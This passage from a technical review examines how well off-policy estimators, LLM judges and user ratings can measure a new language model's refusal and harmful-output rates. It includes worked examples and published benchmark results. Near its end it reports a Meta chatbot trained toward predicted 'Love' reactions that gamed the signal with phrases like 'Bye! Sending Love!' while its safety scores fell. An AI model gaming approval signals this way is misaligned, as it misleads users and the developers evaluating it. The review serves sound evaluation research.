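For rare outcomes, where the error has to be small relative to the rate, they replace D with the divergence between the new model's responses *that have the outcome* and all the old model's responses. In the running example, if both models word harmful answers identically, the exponential of this divergence is 50,000, the average number of records per harmful answer. If the wording differs by 3 nats, it is 50,000 · e³, or about a million, and the whole log would only just reach the threshold. Their upper and lower bounds leave a gap around that point. *Consistency considerations for rare-event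 importance sampling* (2026) aims to close this gap with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

### Why recorded propensities are often wrong

These calculations assume that the developer knows both probabilities exactly. The developer can get the new model's probability by *teacher forcing*, feeding the recorded response into the model and reading off the probability of each next token. Many developers have to reconstruct the old model's probabilities the same way, and errors in the token probabilities multiply across the response just as real differences between the models do. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports an ESS of 26% of the log even when the two models were identical and every weight should have been 1.

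SNIPS cancels an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor, but the effect of token-level errors depends on the length of the response. If the recorded log probabilities are too low by 0.01 per token, the weight of a 30-token refusal is 1.35 times its correct value, and the weight of a 300-token answer is 20 times its correct value. Compliance then counts about 15 times as much as it should relative to refusal, even with SNIPS.

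Sampling settings are a common cause of errors in logged propensities. *Temperature* controls how strongly a system favours likely tokens. The system raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. If the log still stores 0.8 each time the system picks the likelier token, the logged propensity is too low by a factor of 26 after 20 such choices.

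*Top-p sampling* keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.95, and gives all others a probability of zero. Raw probabilities therefore understate the propensity of any response the system wrote, by a factor of up to five million over 300 tokens. The zeros also cause failures of support, because the old system could not have written some of the new model's responses. If the new system also uses top-p, a single recorded token outside its list reduces the record's weight to zero. To avoid these errors, Li and colleagues recommend recording the distribution that produced the token, after all such adjustments.

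If a log stores only text, the developer has to split it into tokens again (*tokenisation*), and the result may differ from the sequence the model wrote. Storing the tokens themselves is safer. If the two models use different tokenisers, their tokens do not match, so the ratios cannot be computed token by token. The exact probability of a text is then the sum of the probabilities of every way of splitting it.

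The same model can give the same tokens different probabilities on different software. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes these differences to the order of sums in attention layers, lower-precision storage and the way programs combine operations. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two software systems running identical Qwen3-8B weights and found positions where the most likely next token differed. When Li and colleagues ran a model in an 8-bit number format, its log probabilities shifted by about 0.02 nats per token. On long responses the shift added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of about 7,000. A developer that recalculates old propensities on new hardware could introduce this kind of error without changing the model.

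Other errors come from outside the model. A propensity depends on the full input, so the developer needs the standing instructions that were in force when the response was logged. If a filter replaces some drafts with a stock refusal, the probability of that refusal is the total probability of all the drafts the filter would have blocked, which the developer cannot calculate from a single draft. If the developer deletes flagged or unfinished conversations, the remaining records no longer follow the old model's probabilities.

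### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before the answer, and the user sees only the answer. If the log contains the reasoning, the developer can divide the new model's probability of the reasoning and answer together by the old model's. This ratio is a valid weight, but it may cover thousands of tokens.

The ratio of final answers would vary less. To calculate it, the developer needs each model's total probability of reaching the answer by any route:

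π(answer | *x*) = Σ π(reasoning | *x*) · π(answer | *x*, reasoning),

where the sum covers every possible reasoning text. Suppose that only two routes lead to an answer. The old model takes route A with probability 0.1 and route B with probability 0.4, and the new model does the reverse. The trace ratios are 4 and 0.25, but both models give the answer half the time, so the answer ratio is 1. With real text, nobody can list the routes. A developer can sample some, but most will lead to a different wording and give the recorded answer almost no probability.

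Keeping the recorded reasoning fixed and comparing only the probabilities of the answer that follows ignores any change in the reasoning itself. In the running example, suppose that both models decide in their reasoning whether to comply with a dangerous request, and then write the same text once they have decided. Every answer ratio would be 1, and the estimated harmful-output rate would be the old model's 20 per million instead of 60.

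### Using fewer tokens

People who train language models often avoid extreme weights by using single-token ratios or averaging the ratios over the response. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that single-token ratios have low variance but are biased, because they don't correct for how likely the preceding text was. The geometric mean of the ratios introduces a different bias. As *VESPO* (2026) points out, it gives responses of different lengths the same weight if their average token ratio is the same. With a mean log ratio of 0.01, the correct weights for responses of 30 and 300 tokens are 1.35 and 20.

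Multiplying the ratios for only the opening tokens is exact if those tokens determine the response's label. If the first 20 tokens always showed whether a response was a refusal, then at 0.01 nats per token, the ESS of 10,000 records would be about 6,700 instead of 25. But two models trained for safety may differ most in those opening words, and some responses begin with an apology and then comply. Harmful content can appear anywhere in a response, so this shortcut is of little use for estimating the harmful-output rate.

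### Weights on categories

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, replace the probability of an exact action with the probability of its category, or of an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes it. Writing *e* for the category, the weight is

w(*x*, *e*) = P(*e* | *x*, new model) / P(*e* | *x*, old model).

The old model only has to be able to produce every category of text that the new model might, rather than every exact text. The method also assumes *no direct effect*, which means that once the request and category are fixed, the exact text does not affect the outcome. If both conditions hold, the estimate is unbiased and its variance is never higher than that of IPS. The weight for a category is the average of the weights for the exact texts in it, so extreme values partly cancel.

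In simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of category weights with 10 possible actions, and 12.38 times with 5,000. Category weights became even more accurate when Saito and Joachims withheld 4 of the 20 features that affected the outcome, because the fall in variance outweighed the added bias. Results were less favourable on real logs from a fashion site with 240 items, where category weights beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs when an algorithm chose the features, but otherwise did about as well as IPS. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) instead learns the features from a model that predicts outcomes, for cases where nobody can specify good ones in advance.

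For a safety rate, the method becomes circular. Suppose the categories are "refused" and "complied". The weight of a recorded refusal is the new model's refusal probability divided by the old model's, and averaging over the log gives

Σ P(*x*) · π₀(refused | *x*) · [π(refused | *x*) / π₀(refused | *x*)] = Σ P(*x*) · π(refused | *x*).

The old model's probabilities cancel, leaving the new model's refusal rate, which the developer already had to know to calculate the weights. More detailed categories don't solve this problem. The new model's category probabilities already give the rate if the categories determine the label; otherwise, the exact text still affects the label, which violates the assumption of no direct effect.

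The log is still needed to estimate user reactions, because running the new model doesn't show how users would react. Suppose users dislike 60% of refusals and 10% of answers to ordinary requests. The developer runs the new model on those requests and finds that it refuses half as often. Recorded refusals then get a weight of 0.5 and recorded answers a weight of 1.005, giving an estimated dislike rate of 10.25%, compared with 10.5% for the old model. The estimate is right only if users dislike the new model's refusals as often as the old model's. If the new refusals are more polite, the estimate misses that improvement because it treats all refusals alike.

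Xiang and colleagues embed responses from both models and weight the old, human-labelled responses so that together they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. This method doesn't use propensities, so it works with models whose probabilities are unavailable. However, similar embeddings do not guarantee similar safety labels. For example, two answers about the same chemical may differ only in whether they give the dangerous quantity.

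### Weights on sets of ranked responses

Bhargava and colleagues estimate how often the response a model puts first in a list is the person's favourite. Ordinary IPS weights the exact ordered list, but their method, SetIPS, reduces the number of possible actions by ignoring the order of the responses. It assumes that order doesn't affect people's preferences, so it needs only the ratio of the set's probabilities under the new and logging policies.

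Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the old model and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the new one. Each model draws two without replacement. The list "A, then C" has an IPS weight of 0.625, and "C, then A" has a weight of 1.6. The set of A and C, in either order, is equally likely under both models, so its weight is 1.

SetIPS also uses more of the feedback. If the old model put A first and the person preferred C, ordinary IPS records a zero, while SetIPS records the probability that the new model would have put C first when offering the same two responses. Here that probability is 0.62. The published formula gives 0.71 because it divides C's probability by the total for A and C. That shortcut is generally exact only when the person ranks every candidate.

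When the person ranks every candidate, both models are certain to offer the same set, so every set weight is 1. In the synthetic experiments, a full list of seven candidates had 5,040 possible orders. SetIPS performed well on these lists, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate method. Bhargava and colleagues also tested real text, using 500 requests from the Nectar dataset, each with seven responses from popular language models. They used the Phi3 model's probabilities for the old policy and mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3 for the new ones. SetIPS was the most accurate method when lists contained more than two responses, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate at every list length.

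These results depend on a short list of candidate responses. Bhargava and colleagues propose taking the most frequent responses to each request and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. In the Nectar test, the seven responses were the only ones either policy could give. In open-ended conversation, a model may never write the same 300-token answer twice, so there are no frequent responses to list. The rescaling also gives every unlisted response a probability of zero, including any harmful ones that the new model gives.

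## Do outcome models and judges improve the estimate?

Importance weights become extreme on long answers because they depend on the exact wording. The *direct method* avoids weights by predicting outcomes instead. The developer needs a predictor ĝ(*x*, *y*), which returns an expected outcome for any request and response. The new model answers *N* requests, and the developer averages the predictions for its answers:

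DM = (1/*N*) · Σ ĝ(*x*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ).

To estimate user satisfaction, the developer can fit the predictor to the rated conversations in the log. For a refusal rate or a harmful-output rate, the usual predictor is a judge.

With a predictor, long answers cause no special difficulty, and the old model need not have been able to write the new model's responses. But the estimate is off by the predictor's average error on those responses, and a larger log does not reduce that error. Suppose that for one kind of request the old model refuses half the time and the new model 20% of the time. Users dislike 60% of refusals and 10% of answers, so they would dislike 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% of the new model's responses. If the predictor is right about answers but predicts that users dislike only 40% of refusals, the estimate is 16%, however many requests the developer runs.

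### Combining predictions with weights

The *doubly robust estimator* (DR) uses the log to correct the predictor. For each logged record, the analyst subtracts the prediction from the observed outcome. This difference is the *residual*. The analyst then adds the importance-weighted average of the residuals to the direct estimate:

DR = DM + (1/*n*) · Σ wᵢ · (*g*ᵢ − ĝᵢ).

If the predictor always returned zero, this would be IPS, and if every weight were zero, it would be the direct method.

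To find the bias, write *d* = ĝ − *g* for the predictor's error on a given response, w for the correct importance weight and ŵ for the weight the analyst actually uses. Suppose also that the analyst fitted the predictor on other records. The direct method is wrong by the average of *d* over the new model's responses, which equals the average of w · *d* over the old model's. The correction has an expected value of −E₀[ŵ · *d*]. Adding the two gives

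Bias(DR) = E₀[w · *d*] − E₀[ŵ · *d*] = E₀[(w − ŵ) · *d*].

The estimator's bias is the average product of the weight error and the prediction error. If either the weights or the predictions are all correct, the bias is zero, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

In the example above, suppose the log records the old model's refusal probability as 0.4 instead of 0.5. Refusals then get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and IPS gives a dislike rate of 21.7%. DR gives these results on average:

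| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct predictions** | 20% | 20% |
| **Wrong predictions** | 20% | 21% |

With both errors present, DR is wrong by one percentage point and the direct method by four. The weight on refusals is 25% too high, so DR overcorrects the direct method's error, leaving an error a quarter as large with the opposite sign.

The size of the bias is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times that of the predictions. Landesberg and Narayan use the standard condition that this product shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, the rate at which sampling error falls. For example, if each error shrinks faster than *n*^(−1/4), the bias eventually becomes negligible.

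Doubly robust estimation comes from research on missing data and medical treatments. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate the probability that people prefer a new model's answer to an old model's. Their estimator converges to the true probability if either the preference predictor or the old model's probabilities are right. If both are right, it also has the smallest mean squared error in large samples of any estimator in a broad class. They developed it for training models and clip its weights in practice.

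A good predictor also makes DR more precise than IPS, because the variance of the correction depends on w² · (*g* − ĝ)² instead of w² · *g*². But long answers still produce the same extreme weights, and if a log contains none of the few very large weights, the correction is close to zero.

Xiang and colleagues prove that DR then keeps nearly all of the predictor's error. In one simulation with a large difference between the models, the mean weight was at most 0.0006 in 95% of logs, although its expected value was 1. The direct method missed a true value of about 9.9 by at least 9.8 in 95% of logs. In logs where both happened, DR did no better. Double robustness holds for the average over many logs, including the rare ones with huge weights.

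Standard direct and DR estimators also assume that the recorded outcomes are fair measurements. Jin and Syrgkanis point out that this assumption may fail when users choose the model they rate.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a judge with a small human-labelled sample and needs no importance weights. The judge labels many answers, people label a few, and the developer adds the average difference between the people's labels and the judge's:

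PPI = average judge label on *N* answers + (1/*n*) · Σ (*g*ᵢ − ĝᵢ).

Suppose a judge labels 100,000 of the new model's answers and classifies 5% as refusals. People label 1,000 of the same answers and find 40 refusals, while the judge found 55 in that sample. The judge overcounts by 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.5%. Survey statisticians have long used similar *difference estimators*, which combine a cheap measurement of many units with an expensive measurement of a few.

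This works because both sets of answers come from the same model. In off-policy evaluation, the human labels belong to the old model's answers. PPI is then the same as DR with every weight set to 1, and its bias is

Bias(PPI) = average residual on old answers − average residual on new answers.

For example, suppose both models refuse 10% of requests. The old model apologises when it refuses, and the judge recognises 95% of its refusals. The new model changes the subject instead, and the judge recognises only 60%. If the judge has no false alarms, it counts 6% refusals in the new model's answers. The human labels on old answers show an undercount of half a percentage point, so PPI gives 6.5%. Collecting more labels on old answers would only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong figure.

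A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor estimated from the data, so a poor judge counts for less. This is sensible when all the answers come from one model. But when the human labels are for the old model's answers, reducing the judge's influence moves the estimate towards the old model's rate.

### Matching old answers to new ones

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, keeps the structure of PPI but gives more weight to old answers that resemble the new model's. The developer needs *n* old answers with human labels, *N* new answers without them, and a judge's score for every answer. The calculation has four steps:

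1. The developer embeds each request and response, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The developer computes the distance between every old answer and every new one.
3. An optimisation program finds a weight for each old answer, with the weights adding up to 1, that makes the weighted old answers resemble the new answers as closely as possible.
4. The developer averages the judge's scores on the new answers and adds the weighted sum of the residuals on the old ones.

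*Optimal transport* provides the measure of resemblance in the third step. It treats each set of answers as piles of earth and finds the way to turn one set into the other with the least work, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance. Each new answer must receive an equal share of the earth, 1/*N*, but the amount each old answer supplies is not fixed, so the plan with the least work takes each share from the nearest old answer. An old answer's weight is therefore the fraction of new answers for which it is the nearest old answer. Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term, which spreads each match over several nearby old answers and makes the calculation faster.

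Suppose ten new answers have an average judge score of 0.55, and three old answers have residuals of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. If six of the new answers are closest to the first old answer, three to the second and one to the third, the correction is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13, and the estimate is 0.55 + 0.13 = 0.68. PPI would weight the three residuals equally and give 0.62.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value under two assumptions about the embedding. The old answers must cover the whole region where the new answers lie, and the judge's error must depend only on an answer's position and vary smoothly with it. The estimate also converges, whatever the weights, if the judge becomes accurate everywhere.

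The smoothness assumption is doubtful for harmful content. If two answers differ only in whether they give a dangerous quantity, a judge that overlooks quantities rates both as harmless. Its error is 0 on the harmless answer and 1 on the harmful one, even though the two are nearly identical. A correction based on the harmless answer's label therefore leaves the harmful answer's score unchanged.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. One part of the error bound shrinks like *n*^(−1/*d*₀), where *n* is the number of human labels and *d*₀ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedded answers vary. Xiang and colleagues estimated *d*₀ at 24 to 29 on real data. With *d*₀ = 24, halving that part of the bound requires about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many labels. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method did much better in their experiments.

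### OTROPE's experiments

In the synthetic experiments, each response was a list of five numbers, and the outcome rose along one direction in that five-dimensional space. Xiang and colleagues shifted the new model's responses along that direction by one, two or three units, and paired them with a judge that ignored the responses altogether. With 1,000 labelled old responses and 2,000 unlabelled new ones, the mean absolute errors over 100 repetitions were:

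| Shift | True value (approx.) | IPS | DR | PPI | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.40 | 7.85 | 4.03 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.32 | 8.65 | 6.04 | 2.71 |

PPI's errors were almost exactly twice the shift, which is the bias the formula predicts for this set-up, and they were about the same with 200 labels as with 1,000. OTROPE was the most accurate method each time, but its embedding gave it a large advantage. The embedding consisted of the request variable and the response's position along the one direction that affected the outcome, which a developer working with real text does not know. In another simulation, which changed the spread of the responses but not their mean, PPI was slightly more accurate than OTROPE.

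The tests on real text used people's choices between pairs of answers from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. The quantity to estimate was the new model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred its answer to an opponent's. Five small language models, with at most about 14 billion parameters each, acted as judges, and a small neural network combined their verdicts. In the Chatbot Arena test, the labelled answers came from Koala-13B, an early open model, and the new models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are the mean absolute errors in percentage points:

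| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 41.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| DR | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| PPI | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| PPI++ | 30.1 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |

The correction let a group of small judges outperform a single judge with 671 billion parameters. In a separate test on RewardBench 2, with a mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses as the target, the error was 25.6 points using the judges alone, 25.8 using the reweighted human labels alone, and 7.1 using both.

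The models' probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the importance weights for IPS and DR. The table therefore cannot show how either method would have done with correct propensities.

OTROPE's advantage over PPI also depends on the data and the embedding. On Chatbot Arena, a new answer was about as close to the nearest old answer as to the nearest other new answer. On RewardBench 2, the nearest old answer was almost six times as far away as the nearest new one. There, OTROPE's errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten repetitions, more than its lead over any method in the table except IPS. Xiang and colleagues compressed each embedding to 128 numbers in the main experiments. With 64 numbers, the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 1.0 point to 7.6, barely better than PPI's 8.0.

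For rare harms, even the best of these results is far too imprecise. An error of one percentage point is 10,000 outputs per million, whereas the new model in the running example gives 60 harmful outputs per million.

### A benchmark of 13 estimators

Landesberg and Narayan compared the main approaches on 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, and five policies answered every request. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four were the same model and prompt with a different random seed, the same model with a changed prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers.

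GPT-5 scored every answer for quality, and its scores stood in for human judgement. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, served as the judge. In each run, the estimators received the judge's scores and between 5% and 100% of the GPT-5 scores for the old model's answers. Landesberg and Narayan *calibrated* the judge by fitting a curve that converts its scores into expected GPT-5 scores. The curve never falls as the judge's score rises. One version also adjusts for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers.

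They ran 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five shares of GPT-5 scores and 50 random seeds, or 16,250 runs in total. The main measure was how often an estimator put two policies in the right order, which random guessing would do half the time. These are six of the estimators:

| Method | New answers needed | Pairs ordered correctly | Best policy identified | Error in average score (0–1 scale) |
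|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | No | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| IPS with stabilised weights | No | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| DR with raw weights | Yes | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
| Direct method, uncalibrated judge | Yes | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| DR with stabilised weights and length adjustment | Yes | 94.1% | 87.7% | 0.026 |
| Direct method, calibrated judge with length adjustment | Yes | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

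The remaining seven were variants of these methods. Adjusting for length raised the direct method's accuracy from 91.8% to 94.4% but slightly lowered SNIPS's accuracy. Combinations of several DR estimators ordered about 92% of pairs correctly.

SNIPS did worse than guessing. Its effective sample size was below 1% of the log for each of the three policies that differed from the old one, and only 26% for the model identical to it. Landesberg and Narayan then replaced the weights with smoother ones based on the judge's scores. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the ordering stayed close to chance. They attribute the poor ordering partly to unreliable probabilities and partly to a limit on precision when the log seldom contains the kind of text the new model writes.

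Stabilised weights nevertheless gave a small error in the average score. With an ESS of 95%, the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the old model's score. That score is a good guess for policies of similar quality, and the error figures exclude the deliberately unhelpful policy. Because the error is small, a developer could easily mistake this for a successful evaluation, even though the estimate contains almost no information about which policy is better.

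Landesberg and Narayan found that DR did slightly worse than the direct method, because unreliable weights added noise to a predictor that was already good. They had expected DR to do best because it uses both the log and new answers. Most of the advantage over SNIPS came from having new answers. Even an uncalibrated judge ordered 90.9% of pairs correctly. Calibration improved the scores more than the ordering, reducing their error by about 70%.

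With 5,000 requests and GPT-5 scores for only 5% of the old model's answers, the calibrated direct method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55 for scoring every answer with GPT-5.

The benchmark is limited evidence about safety. It comes from a preprint and measures general quality, which varies across all answers, whereas harm occurs in very few. The reference scores did not come from people. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano are both OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes, which would make the judge look easier to calibrate than it would be against human labels. Four of the ten pairs include the policy designed to be bad, which should be easy to identify with any method that uses the content of its answers.

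### Auditing the judge for each new model

A curve fitted to the old model's answers may be wrong for the new model's. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend an audit. The developer obtains 50 to 200 reference labels for the new model's own answers and tests whether the average residual is zero. This is the right quantity to test because of a simple identity:

true average − calibrated judge's average = average residual on the new model's answers.

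If the test fails, the developer should refit the curve with labels from the new model or decline to report a score. In the benchmark, the identical model, the larger model and the model with a changed prompt all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31; the calibrated judge overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065, so Landesberg and Narayan warn against letting a model judge itself without an audit.

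A judge that is too harsh on medical questions and too lenient on legal ones can pass a test of its average error, because the errors can cancel out. Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate tests for different groups of users and ranges of scores.

The audit is nearly useless for a rare harm. Suppose a judge labels every answer harmless. In the running example, 200 answers from the new model would include an average of 0.012 harmful ones. In almost 99% of audits, none of the answers would be harmful, so every residual would be zero and the judge would pass.

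### Judge errors and rare harm

A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it does not flag. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and labels a million answers from each model in the running example.

| Per million answers | Old model | New model |
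|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 60 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 18 | 54 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| **Total flagged** | **10,018** | **10,053** |

Only one flag in 186 marks a harmful answer, so if the developer reported the flagged share as the new model's harmful-output rate, it would overstate that rate by a factor of about 170. The threefold rise in harm adds about 36 flags, but the total varies by chance by about 100 in either direction.

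The same judge would be much more useful for refusals. If its error rates were the same, it would flag 19,763 responses per million from the old model and 15,282 from the new one. It would overstate both refusal rates, but the developer could see clearly that refusals had fallen.

If the error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias. Write *p* for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and θ for the true rate. Flags come from harmful answers that the judge catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

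*p* = Se · θ + (1 − Sp) · (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the new model, this gives (0.0100534 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.00006, or 60 per million. The numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the specificity changes the answer completely:

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated harmful-output rate |
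|---|---|
| 98.99% | −52 per million |
| 99.00% (correct) | 60 per million |
| 99.01% | 172 per million |

An error in sensitivity biases the estimate much less. If the judge caught only 80% of harmful answers and the developer still assumed 90%, the estimate would be 53 per million.

The developer needs labelled harmless answers to measure the specificity. With 10,000 of them, uncertainty in the specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard deviation of about 1,100 per million. Reducing that to 10 per million would take about 125 million labelled answers, and a developer who could label that many could count harmful answers directly. Even if both error rates were known exactly, chance variation in the flags from a million answers would leave a standard deviation of 112 per million, compared with 8 for perfect labels.

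The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the new model writes more safety warnings and these raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the formula gives about 1,180 harmful outputs per million instead of 60.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 human preferences between pairs of answers, where the outcome was common, occurring in close to half of cases. The judge there was much weaker, with Se + Sp − 1 at about 0.41, and the correction magnifies errors because it divides by this small number. The correction's typical error was 0.061, compared with 0.004 for a calibration that used the judge's full score instead of a yes-or-no label.

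The result reversed when the calibration sample had a different mix of outcomes from the test data. When 30% or 70% of the sample's outcomes were positive, instead of about half, calibration was off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased. In safety work, developers often calibrate a judge on a sample with extra harmful answers added. A curve fitted to such a sample would greatly overstate the harmful-output rate in ordinary traffic unless the developer adjusted for the added cases.

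The judge's false alarms also make DR less precise. With error-free labels on all million logged answers, IPS had a standard deviation of 13 per million. If the developer adds this judge as the predictor in DR and has it label a million new answers, the standard deviation rises to about 140 per million, assuming false alarms occur independently in the logged and new answers. The judge's mistakes outnumber the harmful answers by more than a hundred to one, so subtracting its predictions adds far more variation than it removes.

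### The lack of a published safety estimate

A search of arXiv for papers since June 2025 found no study that used these estimators to calculate a deployed model's refusal rate or harmful-output rate from user ratings alone, though one search cannot rule out such a study.

The closest work is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, which applied IPS, SNIPS and a form of DR to the logs of a deployed health coach. It estimated task reward and satisfaction for policies that chose among a few tools and styles, so it avoided the difficulty of long answers. A policy that used tools heavily had the highest average reward, but users with low health literacy and high confidence in managing their health did worse under it on both reward and satisfaction. Users with high literacy and little confidence did better.

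## What does a user's rating reveal about safety?

In a real log, most users never rate anything, those who do are not typical of the rest, and their ratings express whether they liked the response. In the running example, we have so far assumed instead that users rate every kind of conversation equally often and that a rating shows without error whether a response was harmful.

### How often users rate

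Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's developers. Over nine weeks, 372 developers held about 6,300 conversations with roughly 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%). Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a message with a heart, known as a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. The running example's figure of 1% of conversations is therefore plausible.

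Some users leave no feedback because they don't know they can, a reason given by 27 people (34.6% of those who gave reasons) in a survey reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024). Users give far more feedback when someone asks for it. In a small trial reported in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants agreed to report on each completed analysis and submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations.

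Users also react in words. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each developer's next message, which gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as thumbs ratings did. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found written reactions in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat and 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. However, these reactions can come only from users who continue the conversation.

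### Who rates, and when

Han and colleagues observed that Love reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot. People often use the reaction to end a conversation warmly. A log of these reactions contains little information about the requests that matter most for safety.

*Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use Microsoft's Bing Copilot, used two samples to guard against this kind of selection. Most of the analysis used about 100,000 conversations drawn uniformly from US traffic. A separate sample of 100,000 rated conversations was used only to measure which activities users were satisfied with.

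The model's response also affects who stays to react. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared how often users sent another message after the same model refused or answered near-identical requests, adjusting for the content of the request. Of 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a clear drop after a refusal, ranging from 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. A further message is not a rating, and a user can press thumbs-down before leaving. But where refusals drive people away, later feedback will come disproportionately from users who got an answer.

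Some raters are hostile. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) distinguished helpers from trolls and found that filters work best when they assess several of a user's messages together. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports tests of such filters in which the most robust method had an error rate of 5% when all users were helpers and 12% when half were trolls.

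The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. A trend in rated conversations may therefore reflect a change in who rates.

### Approval and harm

A user who asks for dangerous help and gets it has little reason to dislike the answer. In the running example, the new model refuses less often than the old one, so if users dislike refusals more often than answers, it gets fewer dislikes on ordinary requests (10.25%, against 10.5% for the old model). Even with a perfect forecast of user ratings, choosing the model with the better ratings would mean choosing the new one, although it gives three times as many harmful outputs.

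Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from almost 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to measure how much users dislike refusals. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled responses and used it to find refusals in the whole dataset. Ordinary responses won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% overall, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary response. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, won 16%.

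Voters were less harsh on ethical refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, so they gave some weight to safety. Kireyev notes that the study makes no causal adjustment, and requests that trigger refusals differ from other requests. The 4% figure partly avoids this problem because both models answered the same request.

Asking people directly about ethics may not produce a safety label. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked participants how ethically appropriate a chatbot's response was. The way the chatbot responded, such as with a direct refusal or partial help, accounted for about 22% of the variance in their judgements, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. Direct refusals drew the most negative reactions.

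A model trained to predict user reactions also learns these preferences. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict Love reactions and found that it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual Love reactions in A/B tests. The scores therefore predicted user approval well but were a poor measure of whether a refusal was appropriate.

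The researchers then trained a chatbot to earn higher predicted scores, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted Love reactions most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. With too much weight on the predictor, models learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

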